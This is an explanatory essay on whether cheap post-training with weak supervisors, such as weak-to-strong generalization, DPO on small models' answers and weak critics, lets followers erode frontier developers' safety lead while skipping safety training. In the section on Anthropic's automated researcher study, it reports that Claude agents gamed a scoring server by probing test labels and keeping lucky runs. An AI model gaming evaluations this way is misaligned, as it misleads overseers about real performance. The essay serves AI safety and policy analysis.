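# Does cheap post-training by weak supervisors erode the safety lead of frontier AI developers?

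## Post-training, weak supervisors and what a safety lead is

Post-training is the second and usually cheaper part of making a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. In the first part, pre-training, a developer runs trillions of words of text through the model. Post-training then turns the result into something that answers questions, writes working code and refuses dangerous requests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make the most capable models, known as frontier models. A developer that is ahead of its rivals can hold a model back for testing, or work on its safety for some months, and still stay ahead.

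In 2025 and 2026, several research groups used small, weak models to supervise the post-training of larger ones, sometimes with good results. This could weaken the position of cautious developers. If a cheap supervisor is enough to bring out a powerful model's abilities, a company with a modest budget may be able to reproduce much of what frontier developers sell, and it may skip their safety work.

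### From raw text to a finished model

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pre-training, the developer shows the model text from the web, books and code, and adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Any sentence can be training data. For example, the target after "The president of the United States in 2006 was" is "George". Pre-training usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026).

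Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. In Lambert's example, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completes a sentence about the US president with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers token by token. One of Lambert's examples pairs a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish with a three-line poem. SFT uses the same arithmetic as pre-training on different data, so it pushes the model towards everything in the answer, including any errors.

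Preference tuning works on pairs. Take a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One answer describes the Apollo program and the collection of lunar samples; another says that people built a special rocket and that two astronauts walked around and came home. A labeller, human or machine, marks the plainer answer as chosen and the other as rejected, and training makes the chosen one more likely relative to its partner. The older way of doing this, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), needs a separate reward model that has learned to predict such choices. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without one, as *Large Language Models* (2026) explains, and so takes less work to run. For each pair it minimises

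−log σ( β · [ log( p(chosen) / p₀(chosen) ) − log( p(rejected) / p₀(rejected) ) ] )

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability before the tuning began, β is a constant that governs how far the model may drift from its starting point, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity falls whenever the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. No term in the formula measures how good either answer is. In principle, then, a supervisor has only to get the order right.

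Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the newest of the common post-training stages. Each item of training data is a problem with a way to check the answer, such as a maths question with its final answer or a programming task with tests that the code must pass. The model attempts the problems, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

Safety training uses the same tools. A developer can include polite refusals of dangerous requests among the SFT answers, or mark a refusal as the chosen answer in a preference pair. Someone who assembles post-training data only for mathematics and coding leaves these examples out.

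Few developers publish what each stage of training costs, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days of pre-training and 9 days of post-training for a model with 32 billion parameters, on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs). The whole run comes to $2.75 million at two dollars per GPU-hour. The difference between the stages is larger in tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens for pre-training the 7-billion-parameter version and 45 billion for post-training the Olmo 3 family, which is less than one percent as many. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts post-training at about 5 percent of the computation for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model of 2025.

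These figures understate what post-training costs whoever does it first. The Olmo team also used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a supercomputer to generate synthetic data for post-training, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). That is more than three times the GPU-hours of the whole 56-day run, though on slower processors. Experiments add to the cost. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that most of this spending goes to work other than the final run, so finding a recipe costs more than carrying it out. A follower avoids much of both costs. The Olmo team published its data and methods, and anyone who downloads them pays only for the run.

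Post-training is also growing relative to pre-training. After the first release, the Olmo team continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, and Lambert expects spending on post-training to keep growing. Cursor, which makes coding software, used more computation to post-train its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train the base model, if Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing article, accurately reports the company's disclosure. Post-training on that scale would not be cheap for an outsider who needed it.

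### Weak supervisors, stronger teachers and stolen weights

Supervision is the signal that determines which outputs training favours. It can be an answer to imitate, a judgement about which of two answers is better, a score or a written critique. At first, people supplied nearly all of it. Models now supply much of it because they cost less and, according to the chapter on synthetic data in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, have become more reliable than people at writing answers to many kinds of question. The model being trained is the student, and the model that provides the signal is its supervisor.

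When the supervisor is stronger than the model it trains, the procedure is called distillation and the supervisor is usually called the teacher. In the technical sense, the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution over the next token. Training minimises −Σ q(k) log p(k) over every possible token k, where q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities, and often requires both models to split text into tokens the same way. The term is also used more loosely for training the student on text that the teacher wrote, which any customer can collect. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that US security agencies warned in September 2026 that China-based companies were doing this with American frontier models. *How distillation is used today and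 what performance uplift it gives* (Lambert) says that distillation mainly supplies a first set of SFT examples, and that a developer still needs a long period of filtering, further data generation and reinforcement learning to finish the model.

A weak supervisor is less capable than its student. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) calls this arrangement "reverse distillation" and explains why imitating a worse model need not make the student worse. The essay compares the student to someone with a textbook full of typos. A reader who knows the language cannot fit the typos to any rule of grammar, so the reader learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. The OpenAI researchers who began this line of work, quoted in the essay, were hopeful for a related reason. They thought the strong model already had the relevant knowledge from pre-training and the supervisor only needed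 to draw it out.

Lambert holds a similar view of post-training in general, citing a small model called OLMoE. When the Allen Institute redid only its post-training, its average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. The model must already have had most of the ability. But Lambert thinks this account fits light recipes better than the compute-intensive ones at the frontier. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* also predicts that the effect will fail once the gap between supervisor and student is large enough, because a sufficiently capable student can learn the supervisor's mistakes as well. How far a weak supervisor can take a strong student therefore has to be tested by experiment.

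A company that sells access to a strong teacher can close an outsider's account if they copy too much, but it can't cut off their access to a small model that runs on their own computer.

Someone who steals a model's weights, or parameters, has the finished model and doesn't need to train it further. The stolen model also keeps its safety training unless the thief trains it away. Frontier developers guard against theft imperfectly. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both companies are at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation, which is enough to protect against ordinary criminals but not state hackers. Better security would do nothing about weak supervision, which doesn't require the leader's weights.

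### Two senses of "safety lead"

A safety-minded developer's lead can be measured in time. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, considers a company that uses a lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. The plan in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* assumes a lead of one to twelve months, most of which the company uses for a pause before it hands further development to AI systems. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models the same idea as a game between two firms, in which the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe and then waits until either safety or the rival catches up.

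*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes two measures of such a time lead. Calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. Catch-up time is the number of months the leader could halt, starting today, and still be ahead. Suppose the leader passed the follower's current level twelve months ago, but the follower can make the same progress in six months because others have shown how. The calendar lag is then twelve months and the catch-up time is six.

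The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* adds up two sources of a follower's progress:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ · (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The last term represents knowledge that spreads from the leader. It closes a fraction δ of the gap each month and drops to zero once the follower catches up. Distillation belongs in that term because it uses the leader's model. Weak supervision fits better under the follower's own research, so it could keep helping after the gap has closed.

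*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) argues that delay is valuable only if safety research turns the extra time into protection. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

The other kind of lead is a practice lead, where a developer is better than its rivals at making models safe. Amodei wants companies to compete on this. Yet a developer with a practice lead may do well to give it away. In one of the happier endings in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, the leading project solves alignment and shares the solution with its competitors, who adopt it if it is cheap enough.

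An invented example shows how a developer's time lead can change separately from its lead in safety practice. Developer A could halt for nine months before B caught up, and A's models refuse 98 of 100 dangerous requests, while B's refuse 70. B then takes a base model from elsewhere, tunes it for mathematics and coding using a small supervisor, and gets to within three months of A. B's training data contained no refusals, and its new model still refuses 70. The time lead has shrunk by two thirds, but the practice lead is unchanged. If A had instead published its safety methods and B had adopted them, B's figure might have risen to 98 with A still nine months ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* also treats the follower's capability and safety knowledge as separate quantities. Something like the first scenario may be happening with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. CBS News'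 *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports researchers' view that such models are closing the capability gap between China and the United States.

### The argument in four premises

The case that cheap post-training erodes the safety lead runs as follows.

1. Weak supervision yields nearly what strong supervision yields. Three sets of experiments test this: Anthropic's 2026 work on training a strong model on a weak model's labels (weak-to-strong generalization), the tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model on the answers of two smaller ones, and the transfer of a small model's reinforcement learning gains into a larger model.
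2. Outsiders can obtain a base model good enough to use it on. The open-weight models test this directly, and the distillation campaigns against American companies indicate what outsiders still want from the frontier.
3. The recipe carries capability without safety. Evidence comes from an experiment in which a weaker Claude model supervised the alignment of a stronger one, and from the refusals of the OLMo models before and after preference tuning.
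4. The law does not reach such training. The compute thresholds in the EU, California and New York decide this.

Therefore the lead erodes.

If weak supervision works and outsiders have a suitable base model, the time lead is at risk whether or not the models they train are safe. Losing it is serious if those models are unsafe, because a cautious developer would have less to fear from a rival that arrived early with equally safe models. Legal duties could still slow a follower down or compel it to do the safety work, so it matters whom the law covers.

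Even then, the leader can use cheap post-training too, so its lead shrinks only if followers gain more from the method than it does. Losing months of lead also does little harm to safety if the developer would never have used them to pause. The best available evidence on whether developers would pause is the rules they have written for themselves about rivals.

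## Training a strong model on a weak model's labels: Anthropic's 2026 experiment

The experiments behind the first premise, that weak supervision works nearly as well as strong supervision, began at OpenAI in December 2023. Collin Burns and colleagues were concerned with human supervisors, not rival companies. They expected AI systems to surpass the people who label their training data. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, for example, nobody can reliably check whether the code is safe to run. No superhuman system existed yet, so they used a large model in its place and a small model in place of the human. Their paper shares its title, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, with the 2025 essay, which takes its hopeful quotation from the paper.

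### Measuring what a weak supervisor recovers

The experiment takes three rounds of training. Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for some task, such as judging whether a text expresses a positive opinion. This weak supervisor then labelled fresh examples, with mistakes, and the researchers fine-tuned the strong student on those labels. Finally they fine-tuned another copy of the strong model on the correct labels, and its score served as the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the student's position between the two:

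PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the supervisor labels 60 percent of test examples correctly, the ceiling is 90 percent and the student reaches 81 percent. The PGR is then 21/30, or 0.7. A student that copied all its supervisor's mistakes would score 60 percent and have a PGR of 0, and one that did worse than its supervisor would have a negative PGR. PGR does not reflect the size of the gap. If the ceiling were 63 percent, a PGR of 0.7 would mean a gain of only 2.1 points. The ceiling is also specific to the student, so a student with a PGR of 1 may still be a poor model by frontier standards.

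With unlimited data, a student trained on weak labels should learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of 0. In practice the data are limited, and the supervisor's mistakes are hard to fit. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did. But this protection weakens as training continues. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the first pass through the data was complete.

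The results varied widely by task. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. That rose to nearly 80 percent when the researchers changed the training objective to reward the student for keeping its own confident predictions when they conflicted with a label. On chess puzzles, the student recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors. It usually recovered about 10 percent on the third task, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, which is the closest of the three to real post-training.

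EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the language experiments with models that anyone can download. Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised the larger Llama 3 8B, and the student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was a performance gap to recover. The group then tried other training objectives, filtered out suspect labels and had the student relabel its own data, but none of these changes consistently improved the results.

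Burns and colleagues cautioned that their strong models had seen plenty of human-level work on such tasks during pre-training, so the ability may have been unusually easy to bring out. That is a flaw in the experiment for anyone who hopes to supervise superhuman systems. But the easy case is the relevant one for a company that wants to reproduce today's commercial models, because it mostly wants skills that people have already written down.

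### Nine Claude agents and $18,000

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), a project from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods. They mainly wanted to find out whether Claude could do alignment research on its own, and weak-to-strong training suited the test because every idea can be scored by its PGR.

The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has eight times as many parameters. Both come from Alibaba and are free to download. The researchers chose them because the gap between the two was wide and because a fine-tuning run took less than two hours. They set three labelling tasks:

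- In chat preference, the model decides which of two replies to a user is better.
- In maths verification, it decides whether a proposed answer to a problem is right. The harder test questions came from AIME, an American competition for school students.
- In coding verification, it decides whether a program solves the stated task. Training used easy to medium problems, and part of the test used harder ones.

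In all three, the student learns to judge existing work, not to hold a conversation, prove a theorem or write a program.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat task and reached a best PGR of 0.23. They then started nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model. Each copy had its own workspace and access to a shared forum, a code store and a server that scored submissions. Each also received a different, deliberately vague direction to explore. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the copies' best method had a PGR of 0.97. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

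Without the vague directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that they finished with almost three times the human score, well short of 0.97. Prescribing a fixed sequence of research steps also made the results worse.

An outsider could afford $18,000, and the code and data are public. But the agents also relied on Claude Opus 4.6 itself, which is far more capable than either Qwen model, and on a scoring server that held the correct labels. The budget includes neither. A company that already has correct labels for a task can train on them directly, without a weak supervisor. The method saves such a company money only if it still works on tasks for which nobody has the labels.

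### How one of the methods works

The researchers later tried one of the agents' methods, EM posterior, on a commercial model. It is named after expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between guessing hidden facts and re-estimating the model that produced the guesses. On the chat task, where the hidden fact is which of two replies is really better, the method had a PGR of 0.78.

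1. Before any training, the strong model compares A and B under several differently worded prompts, with the replies in both orders. Each time, the program records log p(A) − log p(B), the margin by which the model favours A. Three wordings in two orders give six margins, and their average serves as the strong model's opinion.
2. For every pair, the program notes how confident the weak model was, how large the average margin is, how much the six margins differ and whether the two models agree.
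3. From these features it estimates how often the weak model errs on pairs of that kind. It needs no correct labels for this, because it looks for the error rates that make the observed weak labels most probable.
4. Bayes' rule combines the strong model's opinion with the weak label, and each pair receives a probability that A is better.
5. The student trains on these probabilities. Its predictions then feed into a new estimate of the weak model's error rates, and the program recomputes the probabilities and trains again. After two such rounds the student works alone.

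To illustrate the fourth step with a hypothetical case, suppose the strong model gives reply A an 80 percent chance of being better than reply B, but the weak model chose B. If the weak model picks the better reply only 60 percent of the time on pairs like this one, the corrected probability for A is 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or 0.73, so the label stays A. If the weak model were right 90 percent of the time, the probability would fall to 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or 0.31, and the label would change to B.

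Much of the information in the final labels therefore comes from the strong model. The weak model corrects the strong model's initial predictions, so if those predictions are worthless, the procedure has little useful information to correct.

### Tests outside the original task

The researchers applied two methods that the agents had developed on chat to maths and coding. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. The best method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The second reached 0.75 on maths but made coding performance worse. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much worse for code than for maths.

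These figures are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents could submit to the scoring server as often as they liked and some exploited this. One exploit was to change the answer to a single test question and resubmit to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Another was to train with many random starting points and keep the luckiest run. On maths, an agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the weak supervisor. On coding, agents ran the programs. The researchers had foreseen none of this, but Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. Even so, Wen and colleagues concede that unlimited scoring in effect let agents use the test set to choose between methods, so some of the 0.97 may be due to selection.

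In the last trial, which matters most for commercial models, the researchers adapted EM posterior to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems and a set of comparisons between more and less helpful chat replies. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Anthropic's summary describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but the technical report lists it only among the top performers, with a score of 0.78. The null result therefore came from a good method, but apparently not the one that scored 0.97.

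Wen and colleagues think they failed to elicit what the model knew. They had asked the base model for a single letter, A or B, and on production data its preference between them was too weak to correct any labels. They did not try letting it reason before choosing, or scoring longer continuations. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* gives more weight to a second explanation, that the agents had found tricks suited to two models and a few datasets. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge this tendency. The agents' methods exploit structure in the original setting, so they can transfer only to settings with the same structure.

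One trial isn't enough to decide between the two explanations, and they overlap. The immediate cause of both the second method's failure on coding and the failure on Sonnet 4 was that the strong model's untrained opinion carried too little information. Better prompting might fix that, but a follower would have to find the right prompting for each new model and task, and so repeat much of the search. The null result may also not last. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a Claude Sonnet 5 agent post-trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to near the released model's alignment scores.

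### What the student and the supervisor must bring

If the student supplies most of the information, its pre-training should decide whether weak supervision works at all. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this for a simplified learner. In their model the correct answer depends on a single direction in a space with very many dimensions, and training has to find that direction. Pre-training provides a first guess, which they compute from unlabelled data by finding the direction in which the data vary most. A student that starts from a random direction makes no real progress, even with correct labels. If the first guess is close enough, the student's expected squared distance from the right direction after T steps is at most roughly

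r^T · D₀ + (1 − r^T) · D∞

where r is slightly below 1, D₀ bounds the squared distance at the start and D∞ is a floor. The first term fades as training goes on and the second takes over. The floor has one part that depends on the size of the training steps and another that grows with the square of the supervisor's bias. So the student can pass its supervisor early on, but the supervisor's errors limit how far it gets.

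Real models behaved much as the theory predicts. Yao and colleagues tested 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, from successive points in pre-training, each with a one-billion-parameter supervisor from the same family. The task was again to judge which replies are more helpful or less harmful. Weak supervision essentially failed up to about the fifteenth saved version of Pythia. After that, the students improved, overtook the supervisor and levelled off. The experiments covered only this kind of judgement, and the theory's mathematical model of pre-training is far simpler than actual pre-training.

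A finished base model has completed its pre-training, so an outsider who downloads a good one should have a model with much more pre-training than weak supervision needs to work. An outsider without such a model gains nothing from a weak supervisor, because weak labels can replace expensive labels but not pre-training on trillions of tokens.

The supervisor also needs some competence at the task. In the original experiments, it was trained on the same kind of examples that it later labelled. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) removed that advantage by training a small image classifier on ordinary photographs and having it label photographs corrupted in 19 ways, such as by noise or blur. For 11 of the 19 types of corruption, the student trained on its labels performed worse than the supervisor.

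Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak models. The student starts on the examples where all of them agree, then learns during training how much weight to give each model. On three photo collections with a natural shift, such as cameras in new places, RAVEN raised the average PGR from about 2 percent to 16 percent. Plain weak supervision had reached about 61 percent on ordinary photographs without a shift. RAVEN did better on product reviews by unfamiliar reviewers, where it raised the PGR of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from 11 percent to 75 percent. Accuracy rose only from 68.6 to 71.1 percent, because the ceiling was 72.2 percent.

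The medical test is closer to what a follower would want. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters learned from Indian medical exam questions, then labelled American ones to train Meditron-70B, a much larger medical model. The Qwen model scored 25.7 percent on the American questions, and Meditron scored 27.6 percent after training on its labels. Correct labels would have brought Meditron to 36.4 percent. RAVEN, which combines several supervisors, brought it only to 27.7 percent, so combining supervisors doesn't help much when they barely know the subject.

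### Rankings and critiques from small models

Preference tuning needs only a ranking of replies, and Tao and Li found in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2025) that a very small model can provide one. They took 100,000 pairs of chat replies that people had ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, on half the human rankings and had it rank the other half of the pairs. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train student models of up to 13 billion parameters on its choices.

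The students did slightly better than identical models trained on the human rankings of the same pairs. At 13 billion parameters, a separate, larger model gave the students' replies a score of 6.91 and the other models' replies 6.69. When GPT-4 compared replies from the two versions, each won about half the time. A larger supervisor hardly helped, as a student of 1.3 billion parameters scored 4.84 with rankings from OPT-125M and 4.91 with rankings from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. It scored 4.52 with rankings from GPT-4, which was prompted without special training.

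This result is compatible with the 10 percent that Burns and colleagues found on a similar task, because they counted how often the student predicted human choices, while Tao and Li graded what the student wrote. Tao and Li's weak model matched the human rankings only about 61 percent of the time, but it erred mostly where the two replies were about equally good. In 44 percent of the disagreements, the grading model rated the weak model's choice higher.

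Tao and Li also trained a student only on pairs where the weak model had contradicted the human labellers. It still scored far higher than the untrained model, at about 4.0 against 2.2. This may be partly because their recipe first trains the student to imitate the chosen replies, and even the worse reply in a pair teaches a base model to answer like an assistant. The weak model had ready-made replies to rank and thousands of human examples to learn from. When the researchers cut the human share from a half to a sixteenth, the two kinds of student were still about level. The result is good evidence that ordinary chat behaviour is cheap to supervise, but weaker evidence about difficult tasks, where an error matters more than it does in a close choice between two polite replies.

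A supervisor can also criticise the strong model's answers. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weak model commented on the answer, and the strong model revised it. A critic can point out that a condition is missing or that a step looks incomplete without knowing the solution. On competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 71.7 to 75.0 percent with comments from Qwen3-1.7B, which solved 40 percent of the problems on its own. On IFEval, a test of following detailed instructions, Phi-4-14B's score rose from 61.6 to 72.1 with a smaller Phi model as critic.

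Some of the IFEval gain probably comes from the second attempt itself. The researchers reused the most damaging critiques they could find, including ones that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. With these critiques, the strong model still solved 88.0 percent of IFEval questions over sixteen attempts per question, compared with 77.8 percent without critiques or revisions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it did slightly worse with such critiques than with none.

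Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as it would have answered after reading a good critique. Its average on IFEval rose from 61.6 to 68.7. On a set of 121 science questions, its score rose from 38.2 to a peak of 42.7, then fell to 39.3 by the last round. To select good critiques, the training procedure checked whether the revised answer was correct, so the weak critic was never the only supervisor. As with the scoring server in Anthropic's experiment, the signal that separated useful weak supervision from useless supervision came from outside the weak model. EleutherAI had similarly argued in its replication that weak supervision still needs a more reliable check.

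Not every small model makes a suitable critic, either. *CritICL* (2026) finds that the kinds of mistakes small and large models make match closely within a model family and much less closely across families. A follower would therefore do best with a base model that has smaller models in its family. Qwen has them, but the smaller models in a rented frontier model's family are usually closed too.

On this evidence, the first premise holds for chat preferences and some kinds of judgement about existing work, provided the student is well pre-trained and the tasks are familiar to the supervisor. There, an outsider could save most of the cost of human labelling. But the argument about the safety lead depends on the premise holding for the skills that put frontier developers ahead, such as long programming tasks. None of these experiments trained a student to do such work from weak labels alone,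 and the April method produced no measurable gain on Sonnet 4. A weak supervisor can also, at best, raise a student to the student's own ceiling, so how close a follower gets to the frontier depends first on the base model it can obtain.

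## An 8-billion-parameter model tuned on the answers of two smaller ones

In the last section's experiments, weak models labelled, ranked or criticised text from other sources. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), weak models wrote the training data themselves. A small model wrote every answer the 8-billion-parameter student was trained to prefer, a smaller one wrote every answer it was trained to avoid, and no judge compared the two. On standard tests, the student matched a model trained on data from much larger models and a frontier judge.

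They call the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair the "delta". They hypothesize that a student can learn from this difference even when it could already write a better answer than either.

### The recipe

The baseline was Tülu 3, a post-training recipe for Meta's Llama 3.1 base models that the Allen Institute published in 2024. Its preference data start from about 271,000 prompts. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) reports that a pool of 22 models answered them, including some with 70 billion parameters or more. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, scored the answers. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and a lower-scoring answer the rejected one. DPO on these pairs turned Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning, into Tülu-3-8B-DPO.

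Geng and colleagues kept the starting model and the prompts, and replaced everything else:

1. They removed duplicate prompts, which left 264,806.
2. Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a small chat model, answered every prompt. Its answers became the chosen ones.
3. Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, half the size, answered the same prompts. Its answers became the rejected ones.
4. DPO trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on the pairs.

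One prompt asks how many of a pupil's 30 cupcakes are left after everyone in the class gets one, with 24 pupils, a teacher and an aide present. The 3B model correctly answered 4, while the 1.5B model left out the two adults and answered 6. In other pairs of answers, the larger model only gives more detail, or explains an answer that the smaller one states in a word.

Size is only a rough guide to quality, since the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer. When GPT-4o judged the same pairs, it preferred the larger model's answer 80.5 percent of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave a slightly lower average test score than training on the ordering by size, 62.9 against 63.4.

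### Why two poor answers can point the right way

SFT on a weak model's answers usually makes a stronger student worse, because the student learns to write like the weak model. Tülu-3-8B-SFT solved 76.0 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. After SFT on the answers of Llama 3.2 3B, which solves 75.7 percent, it solved 70.3 percent. When it was instead trained with DPO to prefer those same answers to the answers of Llama 3.2 1B, it solved 81.5 percent.

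A toy experiment separates the two effects. The researchers counted the bold section headings in a model's replies and treated a higher count as better. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings per reply when the prompt asked for bold sections. Training it to imitate replies with three headings lowered the count to 4.4, but training it to prefer replies with three headings to replies with two raised it to 81.1. The student had learned to write more headings, and it went far past the number in any example. In some replies, nearly every word became its own heading. Reversing the preference cut the count to 1.1, and using pairs in which both replies had three headings left it at 6.1. DPO rewards any consistent difference between the chosen and rejected answers, whether or not the trainer intended it.

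The result also holds for broader quality, though much more weakly. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 63.9 on eight tests. Training it to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model in the same family raised the average to 64.3, while training it to prefer the 3B model's answers instead lowered it to 63.2. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7.

Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a space with d dimensions, and it labels a point "yes" or "no" depending on which side of the plane perpendicular to that direction the point falls on. One direction, called the truth, labels every point correctly. A model's accuracy depends only on its angle to the truth, falling from 100 percent at 0 degrees to 50 percent, the same as guessing, at 90 degrees.

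A student that is 80 percent accurate is 36 degrees from the truth, and teachers that are 70 and 60 percent accurate are 54 and 72 degrees away. Training moves the student towards the better teacher's direction and away from the worse one's, so on average it moves along the difference between them. The better teacher's direction has a component of 0.59 along the truth (the cosine of its angle) and the worse teacher's has 0.31, so the difference has a component of 0.28 along the truth. This component would be positive for any two teachers of unequal accuracy, however inaccurate both were.

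The difference also contains the teachers' errors. Training helps if

(a₁ − a₂) · (1 − s²) − s · e > 0

where a₁, a₂ and s are the cosines for the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student, and e measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own error. In the example the first term is about 0.10. In a space with very many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly at right angles to each other, so e is usually close to zero. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 percent of randomly drawn teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve the student. Training has to stop in time, however, before the student picks up too much of the teachers' errors.

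Real models are not drawn at random, and the formula shows where that could matter. An error that both teachers share to the same degree cancels out in the subtraction. A fault that is stronger in the better teacher does not cancel out, and it is a bigger problem if the student already tends toward it.

### Results and savings

The researchers scored the models on eleven tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding, truthfulness and following instructions. Tülu-3-8B-SFT averaged 57.2 before preference tuning. Tuning it on the answers of the two Qwen models raised the average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for tuning on the original data judged by GPT-4o.

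The 0.4-point difference is not meaningful. Both teams trained with several random seeds and reported the best run. The weak data's advantage also comes entirely from AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares chat replies; both models average 66.1 on the other ten tests. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for more than a third of the total improvement over the starting model, with its score rising from 12.2 to 36.1. The score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 31.2 to 42.6. Scores on the two coding tests barely changed, with one falling by 1.8 points and the other rising by 1.9.

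The result also held for another student model and another tuning method. Tuning on the same Qwen pair's answers raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT, also an Allen Institute model, from 50.0 to 55.0, while tuning on its own judged data raised it to 54.8. With SimPO, a different preference-tuning method, the Tülu student reached 62.4.

They then built one dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. The student improved more as the difference in rating grew, up to about 0.55, after which larger differences brought no further gain. Improving the chosen answers also stopped helping once they were about as good as the student's own. Two datasets, both pairing the 72B model with another large one, made the student worse. The researchers suspect that DPO taught the student to avoid rejected answers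 that were better than its own.

Dropping the judge saves about $10,000 in GPT-4o fees. Using a 3B model for the chosen answers cuts the computation for generating data to about 6 percent of the original. Tuning costs as little as before. Each 100,000 pairs took four to six hours on one server, so all 265,000 would take 11 to 16 hours. On a server with eight GPUs, this would cost roughly $170 to $250 at the two dollars per GPU-hour used to price Olmo 3. The researchers made many runs to find good settings, and they usually got slightly better results from part of the data than from all of it.

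Ten thousand dollars is a small sum to any company that could threaten a frontier developer. A follower may value independence from a frontier developer's model more. The small size of the training run also matters for laws based on the amount of computation used in training.

### How weak was the supervision?

In the best run, the supervisor was smaller than the student but no less capable. Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 57.5 on the eleven tests, against the student's 57.2 before training. On MATH it scored 63.1, twice the student's initial score, and the student was still far behind after training. About 85 percent of the student's total gain came on the seven tests where Qwen started ahead. Much of the improvement could therefore be ordinary distillation from a model that happened to be small. Distillation does not explain all of it, since the student finished well above Qwen on GSM8K (83.4 against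 77.7) and AlpacaEval 2 (36.1 against 17.8).

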